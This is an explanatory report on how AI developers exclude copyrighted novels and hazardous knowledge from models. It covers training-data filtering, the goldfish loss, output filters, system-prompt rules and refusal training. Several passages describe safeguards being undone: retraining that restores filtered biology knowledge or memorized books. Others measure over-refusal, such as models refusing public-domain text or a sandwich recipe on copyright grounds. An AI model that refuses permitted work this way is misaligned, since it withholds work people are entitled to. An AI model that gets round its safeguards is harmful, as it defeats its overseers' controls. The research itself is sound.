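To keep the publisher's 500 novels out of a model, a developer has to identify them, find every copy in the training data, delete the copies, train a model on what remains, and check the result. Deleting the files is trivial, but finding them all is hard and training is very expensive.

### Finding the novels and training without them

Most training text isn't reliably labeled, so the developer needs the text of each novel to search for, not just a list of titles. The publisher can easily send its e-book files, and should include translations and revised editions, because a search for the English text won't find the Spanish one.

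The crudest way to find material to remove is by its source. Every document from the web has an address, so the developer can drop a whole site or collection of pirated books without reading any of it. This misses a novel that someone has posted elsewhere. A search for identical files finds copies at any address, but it misses copies that differ by even one character.

A near-duplicate search tolerates small differences. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90 percent of their 20-grams, or runs of 20 consecutive words. The test was used to reduce repeated text, but it could also be used to exclude a particular work. A novel of 100,000 words has almost 100,000 such runs, and changing one word changes 20 of them. About 500 scattered changes, or one word in 200, would bring a copy below the threshold, and a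 careless scan of a paperback can easily contain that many errors. A 2,000-word review that quotes 600 words of the novel would also be kept. The developer could instead delete every document that shares, say, 50 consecutive words with one of the novels, but then it would lose many of the reviews too.

Searching training data takes little computation compared with training a model, even when a filter has to judge what each document is about. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran such a filter over their training data in about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, the processors developers use to train models. The filter's classifier used less than 1 percent of the computation that training took.

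Retraining costs far more. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report that the main training run for their Swiss model with 70 billion weights used about 6 million GPU-hours. They estimate that a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs and use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, these figures put the cost between $12 million and $18 million, not counting the chat training, which the developer would also have to repeat. The largest commercial models cost much more to train.

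No developer will spend this on each complaint, so developers normally wait to exclude material until they train the next model, when leaving out 500 novels costs almost nothing. Until then, the publisher has to accept some other measure on the current model. Material that enters training late is a partial exception, because developers save copies of the weights during training and can resume from one that predates the disputed material. Apertus was trained on its collection of European Parliament proceedings only during the last 1.5 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens, so training without that collection would mean repeating a tenth of the run. Novels from a web crawl, however, are usually scattered through the whole run.

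The developer can check the data by searching it again with a looser test, and check the model by trying to extract the novels. An outsider can search the data only if the developer publishes it or the means to rebuild it, as the Apertus and Common Pile teams did. Scharrenberg and Sun (2025), in *Copyright Infringement by Large Language Models in the EU*, argue that even well-intentioned developers often can't prove that a work was absent from training, for example when they have built on someone else's model. Text written by other models creates a similar problem, because those models may have been trained on the novels. Kandpal and colleagues left such text out because it is legally unsettled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

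### Opt-outs, blocklists and the copies they miss

Many owners state on their websites which pages automated visitors may collect, usually in a small file called robots.txt. But developers often train on archived crawls that go back many years, and a site that blocked AI crawlers in 2024 will still appear in a crawl from 2015. These blocks became much more common in mid-2023, too late to affect most of the archived text.

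The Apertus team therefore applied opt-outs retroactively. It checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English-language websites that contributed the most text, and of the top million in other languages. If a site's file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted the site's pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed an estimated 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the multilingual ones.

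The default still favored the developer, because the team kept a site's text if it couldn't reach the site's file, and it didn't check sites outside the two rankings. A novelist with a small personal website could have opted out to no effect. Owners also reserve their rights in page headers and terms of service, and Scharrenberg and Sun argue that software can't read all of these reliably without a common format or registry. They see respecting opt-outs as still a best effort that nobody can properly audit.

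A domain blocklist is a developer's own list of sites to skip. OpenAI told the New York court in October 2026 that it had used one to filter out the news publishers' domains, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). It added that its data from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, was subject to that archive's own robots.txt policy. The court has not ruled on these arguments. Even if a blocklist covers all of the publishers' own sites, it misses the articles that newspapers syndicate to many others. Blocking domains is even less useful for novels, because a publisher's website holds blurbs and sample chapters, while the full texts are on sites the publisher doesn't control.

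Material from excluded works still enters the training data through reviews, plot summaries and less obvious documents. Kandpal and colleagues warn that government publications in the public domain may quote books that are still in copyright. A model trained only on such fragments of a novel probably can't recite chapters. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that about 61 percent of the book passages they extracted from commercial models appeared in neither of two large web collections, which suggests that the models were trained on whole books. Excluding complete copies should therefore prevent most long recitations, even if the quotations remain.

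### Changing where the text comes from

A developer can satisfy some legal demands by getting the same text from another source. Anthropic bought and scanned millions of print books to train Claude, an effort Liu and colleagues identify as Project Panama. Under the Bartz ruling, acquiring books this way was lawful, unlike downloading pirated copies. The change made little difference to the model, because the same kind of text entered training and the training program adjusts the weights in the same way whether or not the developer paid for the file. At an assumed $15 a copy, the 500 novels would cost $7,500, and the model could memorize them as well as it memorized the pirated copies. The purchase might reduce memorization a little if one clean scan replaced several pirated copies.

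Some researchers have tried using only text that anyone may use. The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection from 30 sources, contains only public-domain text and text whose owners let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. This excludes text under the popular licenses that forbid commercial use. A modern novel can be included only if its owner has released it on such terms, so the publisher wouldn't have to ask the model's developer for anything.

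The hardest part was deciding which licenses to trust. People repost copyrighted work under open licenses that they have no right to grant, a practice known as license laundering. Kandpal and colleagues dropped whole sources when they weren't confident that the owner had granted the license. Their search for Creative Commons notices on the web also found pages where the license covered only a photograph, so they checked the thousand largest sites by hand. Even a genuine license can be hard to comply with later, because many open licenses require users to credit the author, and nobody can yet reliably trace a model's output back to the texts that influenced it.

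The team trained two models with 7 billion weights each, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The 1-trillion-token model beat older models of the same size and training length on more than half of the benchmarks, and by a wide margin on programming, but did worse on some tests of everyday common sense. In a smaller experiment that helps explain this pattern, the team trained identical models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The permitted text gave the best scores on two tests of school and academic knowledge, while FineWeb, a collection of unlicensed web text, gave the best scores on most of the others. Papers, patents, government records and code are plentiful under open terms, but personal blogs and writing about hobbies and sports are scarce.

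The supply of data is probably the greater limit. The team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens and included for comparison, did better on most benchmarks.

Apertus has much more text because its developers kept web pages unless the owners had opted out. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, that Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured before chat training. All four models are now far behind the best ones, so only the differences among the four matter here.

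| Model | General language tests (average) | Factual knowledge tests (average) | MMLU (57 academic subjects) | XCOPA (common sense in many languages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 | 69.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 71.9 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

Apertus matches Llama on general language and leads in the multilingual test, but is well behind on facts. The opt-outs are only one possible cause of this gap. About 40 percent of Apertus's training text is not in English, and the team suspects that it set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, too low for the larger model. Only a second Apertus trained without applying the opt-outs would isolate their effect. Scharrenberg and Sun expect that using only permitted text will hurt performance mainly in specialized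 fields, where much of the best writing is proprietary.

### Changing what the model learns from a text

Apertus also uses a method that lets a model learn from a text without learning to recite it. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, call it the goldfish loss. In ordinary training, the loss is a number that measures how improbable the model found the actual next tokens, and the training program adjusts the weights to lower it. The goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the calculation:

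L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability that the model gave to token xᵢ after reading all the earlier ones. Gᵢ is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for one that training skips, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads a skipped token as context for later ones, but training never corrects its guess at that token, so it doesn't learn to produce it there. When the model later generates the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and one wrong guess usually makes the text that follows diverge from the original.

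Suppose a model has memorized a passage so well that it gives each correct next token a probability of 0.999. It will reproduce 256 tokens without an error 77 percent of the time. If training had skipped a third of the tokens, and the model could predict each of those with probability 0.95 from its general knowledge of English, the chance of reproducing all 256 would drop to about 1 percent. For 16 tokens, the chance would drop only from 98 to 75 percent, so the method protects long passages far better than short phrases.

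The gaps have to fall in the same places in every copy of a text, or the model would learn from one copy the words that training skipped in another. Hans and colleagues therefore decide whether to skip a token by a fixed calculation on the tokens just before it, so the same sentence gets the same gaps wherever it appears. They trained a model with 7 billion weights for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss, and none when training skipped a quarter of the tokens. Skipping tokens slows learning, because the model gets fewer corrections from the same amount of text.

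Apertus skips only 2 percent of tokens during training. To test whether the model would still reproduce text, the team planted passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times each. Given the start of a passage, the model reproduced no more of the rest than it did for books that were not in its training data. On average, the longest matching run was about six tokens out of 500.

The gaps alone can't explain a result that low. With one token in 50 skipped, more than a third of all 50-token stretches contain no gap, so a model that had memorized everything between the gaps should often get further than six tokens. The size of the training data probably helped, since the Hubble experiments found weaker memorization in larger collections. Nobody can separate the effect of the gaps from the effect of data size at that scale without a second 70-billion-weight model trained with the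 ordinary loss. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares the two kinds of training in models with 8 billion weights, using a score on which 1 means a perfect recitation. After 128 exposures, the ordinary model scored above 0.95 on most test passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4.

The method failed on famous texts. Apertus largely reproduced 22 of 10,672 test passages, all of them from works like the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. These works appear all over the web in slightly different versions, and a single extra line break can change which words training skips, so the model learned from one version the words skipped in another. The publisher's best sellers are most at risk for the same reason. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that memorization still rose slightly when a model with 405 billion weights was trained further with the goldfish loss,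 probably because the model had already learned the skipped words in its original training.

A publisher that only wants the recitations to stop might accept the goldfish loss, but one that objects to any training on its novels would not, because the model is still trained on them. Hans and colleagues also found that tests for whether a model was trained on a text were only slightly less accurate on models trained with the goldfish loss. Other researchers try to confine what a model learns from chosen material to a separate group of weights, which they can then delete.

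### Excluding dangerous knowledge

Safety researchers have to filter training data by subject to keep knowledge about biological weapons out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with such a filter and some without. They first had another language model compile a list of terms from about 24,000 relevant biology documents. A small classifier then judged the content of any document that contained at least two of these terms. More than 90 percent of documents never reached the classifier, which reduced the computation needed. A stricter version omitted the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, about 8 percent of documents in the main part of training.

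The team tested the models on biology that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but isn't very dangerous itself. The original multiple-choice test was flawed because always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not visibly drop.

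O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as the best safeguards added after training. Even further training on harmless Wikipedia text broke those later safeguards, but it had no effect on the filtered models. This would be expected if filtering removes knowledge and the later safeguards only suppress it.

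This protection depends on how hard the missing text is to get. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on 300 million tokens takes little computation, and that collecting good data may be the main obstacle. The biology collection they used, together with related collections and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. The publisher's novels lack this protection, because anyone with an open-weight model can buy a novel and train the model on it.

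Filtering also can't stop a model from using what a user gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions they could not answer unaided. A model with web search could therefore recover much of what its developer had excluded. An added safeguard that scrambles the model's handling of dangerous material reduced this problem, but no combination of defenses withstood retraining and supplied text together. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from this weakness by giving only trusted researchers access to a database of the excluded material. The team also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training data, which worked no better than filtering alone.

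These were small models without chat training, and a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of what someone could do in a laboratory. Anthropic reported a smaller effect in August 2025. It filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data, and accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Anthropic found no significant loss on other tasks. The two studies used different data and tests, so the smaller drop doesn't show that Anthropic's filter was worse.

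### Selecting by owner and selecting by content

The 500 novels contain almost nothing that would help someone build a weapon, so deleting them would hardly reduce a model's dangerous knowledge. If scientific publishers withdrew their journals, some hazardous papers would be removed as a side effect, but open-access papers and abstracts on the same subjects would remain.

Relying on permitted text could even increase a model's hazardous knowledge. The Common Pile includes openly licensed medical papers and millions of patents, and Comma is strongest in the academic subjects where a safety filter would have the most to remove. Kandpal and colleagues did not test for hazardous knowledge, so their results don't show whether Comma has more of it than similar models.

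Leaving material out of the training data did not make Apertus unusually safe either. It scored 31.9 percent on HarmBench, which measures how often chatbots give harmful answers when prompted for them, so lower is better. Llama 3.3 70B scored 38.8 percent and Qwen2.5 72B scored 10.6 percent. These scores probably depend more on how developers trained each model to refuse than on what they left out of its data.

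The Apertus team also tried to exclude toxic text, which it defined mainly as bigotry, abuse and violence. It used classifiers to find the most toxic 5 percent of web documents in each of nine languages, then deleted them. Some evidence suggests that this kind of filtering can backfire. In a 2025 study, Li and colleagues added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to the training data of small models. Models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text at first, but the researchers could then steer them away from toxicity more easily. This is probably because a model trained on plenty of toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier for later corrections to target. Maini and colleagues also found in 2025 that, after safety training, models trained on filtered data sometimes resisted manipulative prompts less well.

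O'Brien and colleagues reconcile this with their own results by distinguishing knowledge from tendencies. A fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model not trained on them can't easily work it out. But a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or go along with a harmful request, so removing examples of rudeness doesn't prevent it from being rude. This explanation is a hypothesis. The studies of toxic text also used models with fewer than 2 billion weights. Those studies are a reason to test a toxicity filter together with the safety training that follows it, but they hardly justify deliberately collecting abusive text.

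Child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest example of material that developers have both legal and safety reasons to leave out of training data. LAION, a German nonprofit, published a dataset called LAION-5B with links to more than 5 billion captioned images, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 3,000 suspected abuse images among the links, and child-protection experts confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024, it published a new version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organizations.

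The removal was practical because those organizations already kept digital fingerprints of known images, so LAION could find the files without looking at them. Owners of ordinary pictures can't count on having theirs removed. A photographer who sued LAION over one of his images lost in Hamburg in 2024, because the court accepted the copying as scientific research. Removing the illegal images from the dataset also didn't change the image generators already trained on it, and people had already downloaded both those generators and the old dataset.

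## Blocking text at the output and training models to refuse

While the publisher waits for a model trained without its 500 novels, the developer can change the current model's system prompt in an afternoon, add an output filter soon afterwards, and later train the model to refuse requests for chapters. These measures are quick and cheap because they only suppress the text and don't remove it from the model.

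### Checking answers against the novels

A basic output filter looks for runs of consecutive words that also appear in the protected books. The developer takes the publisher's e-book files, converts the text to lowercase, and removes punctuation and extra spaces so that trivial differences can't hide a match. The developer then lists every run of, say, ten words: words 1 to 10, words 2 to 11, and so on. The 500 novels contain about 50 million such runs. When the model writes an answer, the filter splits it into runs the same way and checks each one against the list. A 300-word answer takes about 290 lookups.

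A filter that checks for shorter runs of matching words catches more copying, but it also flags more coincidences, since thousands of books contain the words "at the end of the day". Checking for longer runs misses imperfect recitations. If a model recites a chapter but gets every tenth word wrong, no ten-word run will match, though readers would still recognize the chapter.

A developer with a very long list can store it in a Bloom filter, which the computer scientist Burton Bloom described in 1970. This is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a run, the software applies several hash functions, fixed calculations that each turn the run into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a run, it calculates the same positions. If any of those bits is 0, the run is not on the list. If all of them are 1, the run is probably on the list, but other runs may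 have set those bits by coincidence. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a run on its list, but it sometimes raises a false alarm. With n runs, m bits and k hash functions, the chance of a false alarm in one lookup is

f ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

The term e^(−kn/m) is the share of bits that are still 0. The best number of hash functions is about 0.69 × m/n, which leaves half the bits at 0 and makes f about 0.6185^(m/n). An innocent answer that needs q lookups gets flagged with probability 1 − (1 − f)^q. For the 500 novels, this gives:

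| Bits per run | Hash functions | Memory | False alarms per lookup | Innocent 300-word answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 62.5 MB | 0.8% | about 91% |
| 20 | 14 | 125 MB | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| 30 | 21 | 187.5 MB | 0.00006% | 0.016% |

A service that gives a million answers a day would wrongly flag about 19,000 of them with 20 bits and about 160 with 30. The extra memory costs almost nothing. The novels take up only about 300 MB, so a developer dealing with only this publisher could keep an exact list. The memory saved by using an inexact list starts to matter when the list covers millions of books.

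The developer can also require several matches in a row. Five consecutive matches correspond to a copied passage of 14 words. Even at 10 bits per run, text that isn't copied would produce five false matches in a row in only about one answer in 100 million. The smallest filter in the table then works well, provided the publisher accepts that it will miss copied passages shorter than 14 words.

A developer can keep a Bloom filter instead of the novels, but an accurate filter could be used to recover their text, even though nobody can read a book directly from the bits. Someone with the 30-bit filter and the first nine words of a novel could try every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary as the tenth. The filter would always match the right word and would match a wrong one at only about one step in 36, so they could work through the whole book this way. A court that regards a model's weights as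 a copy of a novel might therefore regard an accurate filter as a copy too.

### Rewriting and steering

The developer has to decide what happens to an answer when the filter finds a match. Chat products usually display words as the model writes them, so the filter must either hold back the latest words until it has checked them or remove text that the user has begun to read.

A method called MemFree acts earlier, checking each word before the model adds it. If the word would complete a run on the list, the software makes the model pick another. This limits exact copying, but the model often continues with something false. *SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a Llama 3 model was asked for the opening of the first Harry Potter book. With MemFree, the model began almost correctly, then described Mr. Dursley as bald and continued with an invented story about the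 family. The user gets a bad imitation of the book, with no warning that it isn't the real text.

BloomScrub uses a second model to rewrite answers that contain long copied quotations. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*. The software checks a finished answer against a Bloom filter of 25-character sequences and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. If a quotation exceeds a set length, the software sends it to the second model with the answer and tells the model to rewrite the answer without the quotation. The software then checks the new answer and repeats the process if necessary. If the quotation remains after a fixed number of rounds, the software can replace the answer with a refusal.

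To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 28,000 New York Times articles, gave it the start of each article, and measured how much it copied. They compared BloomScrub with MemFree, a system prompt, and R-CAD, which lowers the probability of words that the protected text makes likely.

| Method | Answers with a copied passage over 50 characters | Answers with a copied passage over 100 characters |
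|---|---|---|
| No protection | 62.5% | 20.0% |
| System prompt | 63.7% | 20.0% |
| R-CAD | 55.0% | 13.2% |
| MemFree | 33.4% | 0.7% |
| BloomScrub, without refusals | 10.9% | 0.0% |

With BloomScrub, the longest passage that matched the original article fell from 542 characters to 54, and the model answered questions about the articles almost exactly as well as before. When the researchers allowed refusals, no copied passage over 50 characters remained. Many of the passages BloomScrub had left in place were ones nobody could sensibly rewrite, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which is 62 characters long. The guarantee covers only exact copying. A rewritten page of a novel may still follow the original sentence by sentence, and the publisher could object to that too.

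Other methods steer the model while it writes, so that there is less to correct afterwards. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) pairs the main model with a second, safe model and limits how far the main model's choices may diverge from the safe model's at each step. The safe model might be one trained only on permitted text. In the strictest version of this kind of guarantee, which other researchers proposed in 2023, the limit is

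P(passage) ≤ 2^K × P_safe(passage)

where K is the total divergence allowed, in bits. Suppose the safe model gives a fifty-token passage from one of the novels a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, and the developer allows one bit per token. The combined system could then produce the passage with a probability of at most about 10⁻³⁵, even if the main model has memorized it perfectly. The method needs no list of protected books, but the safe model has to be ignorant of them, and the developer has to run two models for every answer.

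*SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2026) intervenes inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret. A small extra network called a sparse autoencoder converts each list into a longer one of mostly zeros, in which each nonzero entry, called a feature, tends to correspond to a recognizable theme. SCOPE identifies the features that are more active on protected text than on general text, and sets them to zero whenever they become strongly active. In tests with Google's Gemma 2 model and news articles, SCOPE's answers resembled the originals less than a randomly chosen rival method's did 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 64.5 percent for MemFree and 25.3 percent for a system prompt. The model's accuracy on an academic test fell only from 67.3 to 66.7 percent.

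These percentages compare methods with one another and don't show how much copying remained. A model also probably doesn't have a feature for copyright itself, since two novels written ten years apart can read alike even if only one is still in copyright. The features probably reflect the style and subjects of the protected texts.

### Filters in commercial products

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, has one of the oldest filters of this kind. According to GitHub's documentation, users can choose to block suggestions that match public code. Copilot then compares each suggestion, along with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against public code on GitHub and withholds any match or near match. Users who allow matches can see where the code appears and under what license, which helps them comply with the license. The 2022 paper that proposed MemFree reported that Copilot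 could still produce memorized code in a slightly altered form with the filter on.

Google's Gemini can stop in the middle of an answer and return the code "RECITATION" as the reason to the software that called it. Google's only explanation in its documentation is that the output may resemble certain data. Developers have complained that this interrupts harmless jobs, such as transcribing a document they supplied themselves. The publisher's own editors could have the same problem if they asked a chatbot to proofread one of the 500 novels, because a filter that checks only the words can't determine who has the right to them.

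The main public source on Anthropic's lyrics guardrails is the *Declaration of Jared Kaplan* (2024), which Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer gave in the music publishers' case. Anthropic specifically trains Claude not to regurgitate copyrighted material, and it built filters for the lyrics of the 500 songs in the suit. Kaplan cites a response from October 3, 2023, about two weeks before the publishers sued, as evidence that guardrails already existed. In it, Claude declined to provide full lyrics and offered a short summary.

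The public version of the declaration blacks out most of the technical details. An unredacted footnote defines a classifier with the example of sorting prompts into harmful and harmless ones, which suggests that one guardrail screens users' requests. But outsiders can't learn how close a match must be before the filters block it, or how often they block something they shouldn't. In one of Kaplan's examples, the model refuses to give the lyrics or chord progressions of Ariana Grande's "7 Rings". Copyright rarely protects chord progressions alone, so the guardrail may have withheld more than the law required.

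### Instructions in the system prompt

A developer can also write rules into the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Prompts for Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the main instructions this model received in the company's chat apps from September 1, 2026. The instructions forbid Claude to recite any part of a song's lyrics, a poem, a book or an article. The ban covers a chorus, a song's last lines, and lines a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song. After refusing once, Claude must also refuse narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation. It may still describe or analyze the work.

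Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared these instructions with the previous model's and found that much of the content was new. He doubts that the timing was a coincidence, because news had broken days earlier that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over training on lyrics. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), he had suggested reading such prompts as lists of things the model did before somebody told it not to.

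The rules make an exception for lyrics and poems first published before 1929. In the United States, works published in 1929 and 1930 were also out of copyright by 2026, so the exception is two years too narrow. In most of Europe, copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so the exception also permits some poems that are still protected there. It doesn't mention passages from old books. Claude must rely on its own knowledge of a work's date, not the user's claims, and refuse if it is unsure.

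The rules also cover copying that no text filter could catch. Claude may not draw a known character, even in a new pose or style. In the prompt's example, a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude is supposed to recognize Sonic from the description, decline to draw him, and offer an original character instead. A drawing of Sonic would share no sequence of words with a protected work, and neither would a new story about a detective from one of the publisher's novels.

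Some of these restrictions go well beyond the law, which lets a reviewer quote two sentences from a novel and a songwriter use their own lyrics freely. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considers Anthropic's copyright instructions excessive and suspects that constantly warning a model about copyright does more harm than the company realizes. He was writing about the previous model, before Anthropic tightened the rules.

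It is unclear how well such instructions work. In the BloomScrub test, a system prompt made no difference, but the researchers used a small model they had deliberately trained on the articles. Large commercial models follow instructions much more reliably. Anthropic can also add a reminder about intellectual property to the conversation when a classifier detects a possible problem. A business that builds its own product on Claude writes its own system prompt, so none of the rules in the chat apps' prompt apply unless the business copies them.

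### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training puts the rule into the weights, so it still applies when the system prompt changes. The developer collects requests about the novels and at least two replies to each, then has people or another model choose the best one according to written principles. Anthropic's principles for Claude include one against copyright infringement, and OpenAI's published rules for its models include respecting creators' rights.

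One common method is direct preference optimization, which adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(a)/P₀(a)) − log(P(b)/P₀(b))])

Here a is the preferred reply and b the rejected one. P is the probability that the model gives a reply now, and P₀ is the probability before this training began. β scales the difference, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favors a over b more than it did at the start.

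The preferred reply to a request to recite chapter 3 might decline and offer a summary, while the rejected reply recites the chapter. But if every example that mentions the publisher's novels rewards a refusal, the model may learn to refuse whenever it sees one of the titles. The training data therefore also needs examples in which the preferred reply names the murderer or explains the ending. *CopyShield* (2026), which tested defenses on two models that had memorized five novels, used preference data designed for each kind of task because the researchers expected the training to otherwise suppress factual answers along with the copied text.

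Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with that of a Chinese model. They identified a feature in gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which may be a result of training the model to refuse. When they strengthened the feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they weakened it, the model attempted requests it would normally decline, but it usually invented the text instead of reciting the real text.

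This shows that the refusals depend on something separate from the memorized text, but it doesn't show that the text is absent from the model. The model may never have memorized those works, or the intervention may have disrupted its recall, since its writing became much less coherent. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu et al.) found that further training could bring back long passages from copyrighted books in commercial models that had learned to refuse.

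Software can also check whether a refusal is justified. The defense that Liu and colleagues propose in *SHIELD* detects which work a request concerns, checks its copyright status through web services, and gives the model the result along with examples of when to refuse. It raised refusals of requests for copyrighted best sellers to between 92 and 100 percent in five commercial models. The developer can update the records each January, when another year's works leave copyright, without retraining the model.

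### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. Its answers broke off with an error message however users phrased the request. People soon found other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

Some of these men had reason to complain about ChatGPT. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had been convicted in a bribery scandal that he had actually reported. Turley, an American law professor, had written that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist, but he had not sued. Scorza sat on the board of the Italian privacy regulator, which had forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month in 2023. Zittrain, a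 Harvard law professor, and Faber, a television journalist, had no publicly known complaints.

OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT could write it again within days. The company didn't explain how his name had got into the tool or why the other names were there. The block was probably a filter on the product rather than something the model had learned, because answers stopped mid-sentence and programmers who used OpenAI's models directly had no trouble with the same names. The block on Hood's name was probably linked to legal and privacy complaints, and some of the others may have been too, but OpenAI never confirmed this.

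Blocking a name is an effective way to stop a false accusation because the model can't write the accused person's name. But the block also affects everyone else with that name. A teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to tidy up a class list. Somebody could also, in principle, have put a blocked name on a web page to stop ChatGPT from summarizing it. Blocking Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from calling him a criminal, but it also stopped ChatGPT from telling people that he had exposed the bribery.

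### How often models refuse wrongly

A tester has to request both copyrighted and public-domain text to see whether a model distinguishes them. In their 2024 *SHIELD* study, Liu and colleagues requested text from best sellers still in copyright and from old books and poems in the public domain. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused.

| Model | Copyrighted books | Public-domain books | Public-domain poems |
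|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75 | 75 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 17 | 14.5 |

Only GPT-4o clearly distinguished copyrighted books from those in the public domain. Claude 3 Haiku refused both equally often, and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused only public-domain books. GPT-4o's 49 percent refusal rate is an average of 98 percent for direct requests for a named book and zero for requests in the other form, so its refusals depended heavily on wording. It refused 80 percent of direct requests for books that are copyrighted in only some countries. There may be no right answer for these books unless the developer knows where the user is.

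A low rate of copying doesn't prove that safeguards work. *LLMs and Memorization* (2024) compared seven models and found that OpenGPT-X produced almost no protected text. The model couldn't recite long passages from public-domain books either, presumably because its training data contained few books.

These models are long out of date, but later tests also found large differences between companies. According to *RECAP* (2025), Claude 3.7 refused 96.2 percent of requests to continue a supplied passage from a book, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 85.2 percent. GPT-4.1 refused 2.9 percent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 refused 1.6 percent. The publisher could therefore get nearly opposite impressions of the problem from two chatbots that had memorized its novels equally well.

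Some refusals had no legal basis. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT models sometimes cited copyright when asked to repeat text from Wikipedia, whose license lets anyone copy it if they give credit. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Fifty of these asked for a single word from a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter book. Models only had to pick one of four letters and state how confident they were. Some OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models still declined, mostly on copyright grounds. Anthropic's models and the newer Gemini 3 models almost never did, and gave low confidence when they were unsure.

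Models rarely refuse to answer questions about a book's contents. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books, half of which had faced restrictions, and the models refused 0.07 percent of the time. The study concerned controversial content rather than copyright, but it suggests that models are far more likely to refuse to recite a book than to discuss it. *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (2024) found that most models also seldom refused to paraphrase or translate protected text, and refused only slightly more often to repeat it word for word. A translation of a whole novel needs the copyright owner's permission just as a copy does, but a filter built from the English text wouldn't detect it.

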